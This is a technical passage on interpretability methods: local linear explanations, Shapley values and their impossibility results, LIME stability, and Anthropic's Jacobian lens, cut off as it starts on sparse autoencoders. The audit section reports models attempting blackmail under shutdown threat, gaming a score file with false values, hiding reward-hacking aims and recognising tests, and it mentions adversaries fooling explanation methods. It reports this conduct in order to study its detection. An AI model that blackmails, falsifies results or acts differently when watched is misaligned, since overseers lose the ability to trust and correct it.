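For a smooth function, the error of the gradient approximation depends on curvature. If the second derivative in every direction is at most $M$ in size, then at distance $r$ from the input

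$$|f(x+h)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot h|\le \tfrac{M}{2}\,r^2 .$$

Doubling the distance can therefore quadruple the error. An inspector who tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ can trust the explanation up to a distance of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$, which is 0.1 if $M=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. But the inspector needs to know $M$, which queries alone can't establish.

A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, so there the gradient gives the output exactly. The approximation can fail only after some unit switches on or off. Let $z_i(x)$ be the input to unit $i$ before the ReLU. Within the region $z_i$ is linear, so a step $h$ changes it by $\nabla z_i\cdot h$. The shortest step that brings it to zero goes straight along the gradient and has length $|z_i|/\|\nabla z_i\|$. The unit with the smallest such distance sets the reach:

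$$r(x)=\min_i \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|}.$$

(Units with a zero gradient can't switch inside the region and drop out of the minimum.)

The two-unit network from the previous section is $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$. At the point $(1,\,0.4)$, the first unit's input is 1.4, with gradient $(1,1)$, so its boundary is $1.4/\sqrt2\approx0.99$ away. The second unit's input is −0.1, with gradient $(0,1)$, so its boundary is 0.1 away. The reach is the smaller distance, 0.1. Beyond the second unit's boundary, the network's gradient changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$, which reverses the effect of $x_2$. At $(1,\,0.8)$, the linear explanation gives 1.8, but the network returns 1.2.

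The reach is a guarantee for the worst direction, so the explanation may stay exact over a longer distance in other directions. For example, increasing $x_1$ alone never crosses a boundary, so the explanation stays exact however large the increase. In large networks, the reach can also understate how far the explanation remains a good approximation. With thousands of units, some boundary will usually lie very close to the input, but crossing it may hardly change the gradient because it switches only one unit.

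A fitted explanation has no sharp limit of this kind, because it averages over the bends. Suppose an inspector samples points from a normal distribution centered on $(1,\,0.4)$ and fits a plain linear model to the network's outputs. The fitted weights equal the network's gradient averaged over those points, and they depend heavily on how widely the points are spread.

| Standard deviation of the copies | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ |
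|---|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient itself) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.08 |

Each row is correct for some neighbourhood, so an explanation should give the neighbourhood's width along with the weights. An applicant who reads only "the weight on $x_2$ is 0.26" doesn't learn that a small increase in $x_2$ helps at the full rate or that a larger one does harm.

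### A language model as a set of matrices

Most language models don't use ReLU units, so they have no linear regions to measure. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write these models' output as an exact linear function of the input, but only for one input at a time.

The method relies on the fact that each operation in these models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. There are three kinds of operation to deal with:

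- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden holds that divisor at the value it took when the model read the prompt.
- A gated activation multiplies a number by a factor between roughly 0 and 1, as in $\mathrm{Swish}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. Golden holds the factor fixed.
- Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors from different token positions. Golden holds the weights fixed, which leaves a sum of linear terms.

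With these quantities frozen, the whole model is a chain of matrix multiplications. Its output vector, from which the model picks the next token, becomes

$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^* ,$$

with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, after the programming command that tells the software to treat the frozen terms as constants.

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The reconstructed output differed from the real one by a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more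 precise, so the remaining error comes from rounding.

An exact linear explanation can still be large. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 entries, so the matrix for one input token has $3{,}072^2$, or about 9.4 million, entries. For an eight-token prompt, the explanation of a single predicted token contains about 75 million numbers.

The matrices are much simpler than their size suggests. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its main directions. Golden measures simplicity with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank of 1 means that only one direction matters. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 and 1.06 in Llama 3. Storing one input direction, one output direction and the strength of the pair takes 6,145 numbers,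 though matrices for later tokens need more. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most".

Near-perfect reconstruction does not by itself show that a matrix captures how the network computed its output. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the rank-1 matrix $yx^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ sends $x$ exactly to $y$ but contains no information about how the network got there. Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights, and a pilot experiment gives some evidence that they capture meaning. He took the matrices that a middle layer produced for "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into the same layer while the model continued other prompts. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B described the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper shows three such cases.

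Golden says the linear map holds only at the input where he computed it. A short distance away, he writes, the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different". The revised paper therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear. For a single Swish function at $x=2$, the frozen factor is 0.881, and $0.881\times2$ gives the correct output, 1.762. At $x=2.1$, the frozen map gives 1.850, but the true output is 1.871. The ordinary tangent line at $x=2$, with slope 1.091, is off by only 0.0002. Freezing the factor discards the part of the slope that comes from the factor's own change, so the detached Jacobian predicts the effect of small input changes less accurately than the plain gradient.

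Golden thinks the neighbourhood around an input matters less for language models, because real inputs are sequences of whole tokens, not points in between. That is a fair reply to the objection about small steps, but rewording a prompt still produces a new set of matrices, and the old set doesn't predict how the model will respond to the reworded prompt.

### Shapley values measure from a baseline

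SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, also gives each feature of one input a number, but it answers a different question. It divides up the difference between the network's output on this input and its average output on a set of reference inputs, known as the baseline. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

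$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Feature $i$'s share is the average change in expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The formula comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee show that it is the only additive rule with three properties: the shares add up to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

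The same numbers also come out of a regression like LIME's, provided that a copy with $s$ of the $M$ features present gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

With ten features, SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy of the input that keeps either one feature or nine, and 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. LIME's weights fall as copies move away from the input, while SHAP's fall and then rise again. A SHAP value is therefore not a local slope. Even for a linear model with independent inputs, it is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[x_i])$, the model's coefficient for the feature times the feature's difference from its average.

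In the two-unit network, the output rises from 0.4 at the single reference input $(0,\,0.6)$ to 1.4 at $(1,\,0.4)$. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 1, whether it changes before or after $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ from 0.6 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the output rises until $x_2$ reaches the bend at 0.5, then falls by the same amount. SHAP therefore gives $x_2$ a value of 0, although the output at $(1,\,0.4)$ responds to $x_2$ as strongly as to $x_1$.

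### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a cancer-trial study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that such readings have no general justification for rich classes of models.

The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to $f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$, where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's value depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

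Now suppose a user wants to choose between two hypotheses about the model within a distance $\delta$ of the input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The user sees only the attribution. Call the test's sensitivity its worst-case chance of detecting the second hypothesis, and its specificity its worst-case chance of accepting the first when that is true. For every possible test,

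$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves equality.

The proof needs only models that depend on one feature. For these, completeness and linearity force the attribution to equal the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. Part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, and changing the function there can give the attribution any value without affecting the behaviour in question. A function that rises in the neighbourhood and one that falls there can therefore receive the same attribution, so a test that uses only the attribution cannot distinguish them.

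The argument assumes that the baseline puts some probability just outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes those that follow either hypothesis near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they don't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change in one feature, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive model from an insensitive one, while complete and linear methods can still fail. This guarantee covers only tiny changes, and the gradient can also mislead about larger ones.

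A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave so badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. They checked the predictions by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests covered single pixels, which few inspectors would care about.

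### Narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question exactly and query the model about it. To find out whether a model responds to one feature, sample $n$ values of it within the neighbourhood and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change no faster than $L$ times the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability at least

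$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries about one feature give 92% confidence. Reaching the same confidence for ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the count grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying is therefore practical for questions about a single income field but not about a whole image.

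Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative about a model known only to be differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. The error bound for smooth functions illustrates the general idea, since a gradient constrains the function's value at another point only if the curvature is limited.

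However, single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows. The paper also proves a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes cases in which even exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, so poor estimates are not the only problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and asks researchers to report the baseline and how they altered the input alongside every ranking. A SHAP chart would be hard to act on without these details, as the zero for $x_2$ shows.

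### Running the explanation again

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the method to be fairly robust to this noise because distant copies have little influence on the fit. A common check is to repeat the explanation and average the rank correlation between every pair of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for document images.

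Recent measurements suggest that the noise depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compared explanations of two classifiers, a small neural network and a set of boosted trees, that predict how business processes will turn out. The datasets on which LIME was stable often differed between the two classifiers (a correlation of 0.43, against 0.88 for the paper's own method). For the neural network, LIME also became less stable as the recorded processes grew longer. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found lower stability scores for LIME than for SHAP throughout. On German credit data, LIME's score was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted tree model.

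SHAP's advantage depends on how its values are computed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, where its values barely changed between runs. Exact SHAP values have no sampling noise, but estimates from a limited number of feature sets do. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites an analysis that found the variance of these estimates too large to ignore at practical sample sizes.

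An explanation can also be stable without being faithful, as with the value of 0 for $x_2$ in the two-unit network, which is the same on every run. Nor does a good fit guarantee a stable explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measured how much LIME's weights vary between random seeds, then changed how the model's numerical inputs were divided into ranges. The weights changed, but the $R^2$ of LIME's local fit stayed essentially constant, so the check that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend would not have detected the change.

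Many of the altered copies look unlike any real input, so someone who wants to deceive an inspector can build a model that treats them differently from real ones. The same paper describes earlier work in which an adversary used this method to make LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

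## Can an averaged linear map read a language model's representations?

The matrices that exactly reproduce a language model's output work for only one prompt, so an inspector has to recompute them for each new prompt. A fixed matrix that worked for every prompt would be far more convenient, even if it were only roughly right. Every language model contains one candidate, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token.

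### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies $W_U$ to the residual stream at an earlier layer and skips the remaining layers. Sorting the resulting scores, called logits, gives a ranked list of words for each layer and token position. The lists usually make sense near the end of the network, because the last few layers leave much of the stream unchanged. They turn into noise at earlier layers, because a concept can have different directions at different layers.

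Suppose a model's stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has two words. $W_U$ takes the score for "the" from the first number and the score for "Mars" from the second. A middle layer represents Mars as $(1,0)$. The later layers cancel the first number and add three times its value to the second, so the final vector is $(0,3)$ and the model outputs "Mars". But the logit lens, applied at the middle layer, returns "the".

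The tuned lens is meant to correct for such changes. It uses a separate linear map and constant for each layer, trained so that the resulting word scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It therefore predicts the output well, but that is different from reading what the layer contains. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, displacing "Mars". The logit lens found both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens only because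 of its constant, which is the same for every input.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, correct for the changing directions with derivatives instead of a fit. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and build it as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at every layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.
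2. Compute how a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final layer's stream at the same position and at every later position $t'$. Each of these Jacobians is a square matrix with as many rows as the stream has entries.
3. Average the matrices over positions, and then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data.

The result is one matrix per layer,

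$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, the inspector multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's usual normalisation and multiplies by $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The top entries are the words that, on average across contexts, this activation makes the model more likely to output now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

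In the two-number example, the later layers have the Jacobian

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,3)$, so the J-lens reads "Mars" at the middle layer.

Each $J_\ell$ is as large as one of Golden's matrices for the same model, but the inspector computes it once and can then read any activation at that layer with one matrix multiplication. Building the lens takes one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) for each entry of the stream on each prompt, but it doesn't need many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from 10 prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and the other 990 improved it only modestly.

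### What averaging keeps and discards

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when a certain direction is active and the particular way the model uses that direction in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency and removes most of the prompt-specific effect. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the score for "no" by 2 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses the direction even though it matters in every prompt.

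Averaging over later positions also lets the lens pick up words that the model isn't about to output. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Models tend to look up what they have learned about Jordan as soon as they reach his surname, when "basketball" is an unlikely next word but will be a likely one a little later. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later positions.

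He also explains why derivatives should work better than a regression from middle layers to the final one. A regression captures anything that tends to follow from the current content, including conclusions that later layers haven't computed yet. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger that processing, so it stays closer to what the stream contains now.

The J-lens is a first-order approximation only in a loose sense. It multiplies the whole current activation by an average of slopes measured on other prompts, so it has no error bound, unlike the gradient of a smooth function at a single input. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it reads anything real.

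Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four, while the tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets. On questions that take several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

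The tuned lens agrees best with the model's own next-word prediction, and the J-lens agrees least through most of the network, which reverses the earlier order. Choosing among the three by this measure would therefore favor the lens that reveals least about the model's intermediate steps.

### The J-space

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of lens vectors can usually produce any activation in many different ways, and describing an activation as such a combination would not rule anything out.

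Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse, nonnegative combinations. The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors of the form

$$a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots+a_kv_k,\qquad a_i\ge0,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are any $k$ lens vectors and $k$ is usually at most 25. With three lens vectors in a plane and $k=1$, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which an algorithm finds approximately, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

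The researchers chose the number 25 by adding lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the layers where the lens works, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Many of these vectors represent facets of the same idea, as neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in their commentary. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at a time across all these layers, and one or two at any single layer.

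Even with 25 vectors, the J-space component accounts for less than 10% of the variance of the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. It would fail any ordinary test of how faithfully it reconstructs the residual stream. The case for it depends on showing that this small part plays a role in the model's computation that the rest of the activation doesn't.

The J-space also carries readable content only in a band of layers, from about 38 to 92. The lists are mostly noise in earlier layers, and in later ones they switch to the next word the model will output. These boundaries could be a side effect of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the first one without using it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation moved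 smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the network does change at that depth, but a better lens might still find readable content in earlier layers.

### Swapping, injecting and removing concepts

A word can appear in a readout without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another by swapping the activation's strengths along the two lens vectors and leaving everything else unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When "spider" is swapped for "ant", the model answers 6.

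On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number, because both swaps should take effect at the same depth if the vector for "ant" simply contained some of the vector for "6".

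A stronger control compares the J-space with the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept, without using the lens. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. They then tried swaps with each part, on two-step questions and on a simpler task in which the model picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and names it. They also swapped the remainder while holding the J-space at its original values.

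| Part exchanged | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

(For naming, success means that the new item reached the model's five likeliest outputs. For two-step questions, the new answer had to come first.)

The J-space component makes up only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step questions, yet it accounts for most of the effect. The last row suggests that much of the remainder's effect comes from changing the J-space at later layers. These results are the best evidence that the lens finds something that affects the model's answers, rather than just a convenient label.

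Injection gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model processed the question. In most trials the model named the planted concept, and the word didn't appear earlier in its reply. Adding the remainder of a concept's direction rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength. The reports also depended on a small set of attention heads that copy lens vectors from one position to another. Switching off the 1% of heads that do the most copying lowered the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower it.

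Swaps are much less reliable for some concepts than for others. One test checked whether the same swap could change the answers to four questions about a country, such as its capital and language, and did the same for months, animals and number words. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

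At every position, Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was likely to output next. Ten is fewer than half of the about 25 vectors that are typically active, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. When they did this over the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarisation and analogies fell below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps served the same purpose as the missing activations.

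### Used but unreadable, readable but unused

The most informative experiments for an inspector are those where the readout doesn't match how the network behaves. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and, while it processed a question about each passage, swapped the language for another in the J-space. After the swap, the model said a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so its presence didn't indicate whether the model was using it.

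The opposite case involved text with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, so it was using the count, but in a form that the lens can't read. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

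The lens may show some steps of a calculation and miss others. For $(4+17)\times2+7$, Opus 4.5's readout shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Separate interventions confirmed that each number matters at about the depth where it appears. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 21 or 42 changed the answer as expected, but swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space and that only its result enters.

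A word in the readout suggests that the model is using that concept, which an intervention can confirm or refute. A missing word is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept, especially for behaviour that training has made routine. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not appear in the lens's readout at all.

### What the lens found in audits

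Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's alignment audits, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

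To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, they removed the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words. Across 180 runs, the model said outright that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%), up from none, but in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. They compared these results with those of an undisturbed model, so we can't tell how much of the change came from removing these particular words and how much from disturbing the network at all.

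In another case, from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. In a third case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply without explanation. The readout at those results contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection".

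Relevant words turned up in all six scenarios, but hand-picked examples don't give a success rate. The amount of output also makes it easy to find something suggestive. A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with 25 words each, produces 625,000 words. An inspector who already suspects blackmail can search that list for "leverage", but one who suspects nothing has to decide which words matter.

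Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained two models to misbehave, and each had a normal model to compare with, which allowed a more systematic test. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which made it misbehave more broadly. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often "fake", "secretly" and similar words appeared among the map's top ten words at the start of its reply. These words were common in the misbehaving model and almost absent from the normal one. They still appeared, though less strongly, after safety training had made the model behave well in ordinary chat. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and weaker over the words the model chose for itself. There was no signal on requests that didn't involve code.

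The second model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt tested, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the normal model, and neither showed up with the logit lens in the misbehaving one.

In both tests, the researchers knew what was wrong and could choose the words to count. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice "reward" among two dozen unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

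Gurnee and colleagues also tried using the lens to detect automatically when a model recognises that it is being tested. They scored each position by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" stood out against 100 unrelated words. They compared these scores with flags from a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences but needs more compute. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. The lens score separated these from the unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853.

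That is a useful signal, but recognition of a test was rare in this data. A cut-off roughly in line with this AUC could catch two thirds of the flagged positions and wrongly catch 15% of the others, which would mean finding about 130 flagged positions along with some 14,000 false alarms. The flags came from another imperfect tool, so the AUC measures agreement between two methods. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use provides more direct support. It lowered the average lens score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

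In a final comparison, an automated auditor assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It could consult the J-lens, a natural-language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features (the subject of the next section). Another model graded each assessment out of ten. The J-lens did about as well as the natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. It did somewhat better than sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. The correct answers came from an earlier study that used natural-language autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage.

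In one of the two transcripts where the J-lens fell short, the user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the earlier study, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at the positions before that word, so the auditor rejected the claim. The lens may have missed something, or the other tool may have been wrong, and there is no independent way to establish what the model represented.

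### Reproduction on an open model

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because its weights are not public. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. He considers it overwhelmingly supported that models store intermediate results in a shared working memory, but he doubts some of the finer claims about that memory's properties. He thinks those findings may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models.

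In his reproduction, Nanda considers an alternative explanation for the swap experiments. For a prompt such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities and get a result close to "Paris", without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping "France" would then change the answer without changing an intermediate step. If so, swapping the country and swapping the city should work about equally well. In Claude, the country swap was more effective in the relevant layers, which counts against the alternative, but the two swaps were comparably effective on some of the prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen. He still thinks the alternative unlikely, and finds other cases harder to explain this way, such as a swap of a planned rhyme that changed the words leading up to it.

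Nanda is less convinced of the lens's practical value than of the scientific result. He expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses during audits, but to produce many false positives and sometimes not help at all. He adds that its errors probably matter more when researchers intervene on representations than when they only read them, because adding or removing an inexact direction also adds or removes whatever else that direction contains.

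The paper's title refers to a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but Anthropic says the experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the readout contains "black", and the inspector has to guess the rest. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. The readout also doesn't show how words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top words at some positions, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

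The template lens, one of two extensions tried, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, it averages the model's activations at points where that word would naturally come next, then adjusts the average to distinguish it from the other words' averages. On two-step questions, it read intermediate concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, while the J-lens got much worse as concepts became longer. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

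The oracle lens avoids a fixed vocabulary by training one model to propose short phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction. At an ordinary point in the blackmail emails, it produced "expose his affair and". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling so that all directions counted equally. Training two extra models takes much more compute than using the J-lens, whose main advantage is that it needs no training.

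## Can a network be summarised part by part with sparse features?

The Jacobian lens can show "spider" in the middle layers of a model that then answers "8", but it doesn't show how the model got from one to the other. To trace such steps, researchers summarise the network one part at a time. They keep the original arrangement of layers and token positions, but replace individual layers with stand-ins built from sparse features. These features are directions in activation space, learned so that only a few are active on any one input. An inspector can compare each stand-in with the layer it replaces, which is much less work than describing the whole network. But small errors in individual stand-ins can add up when many stand-ins run together.

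### Sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things is superposition: the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes the strengths $z$ of $n$ features, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. It then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

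$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of activations, of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

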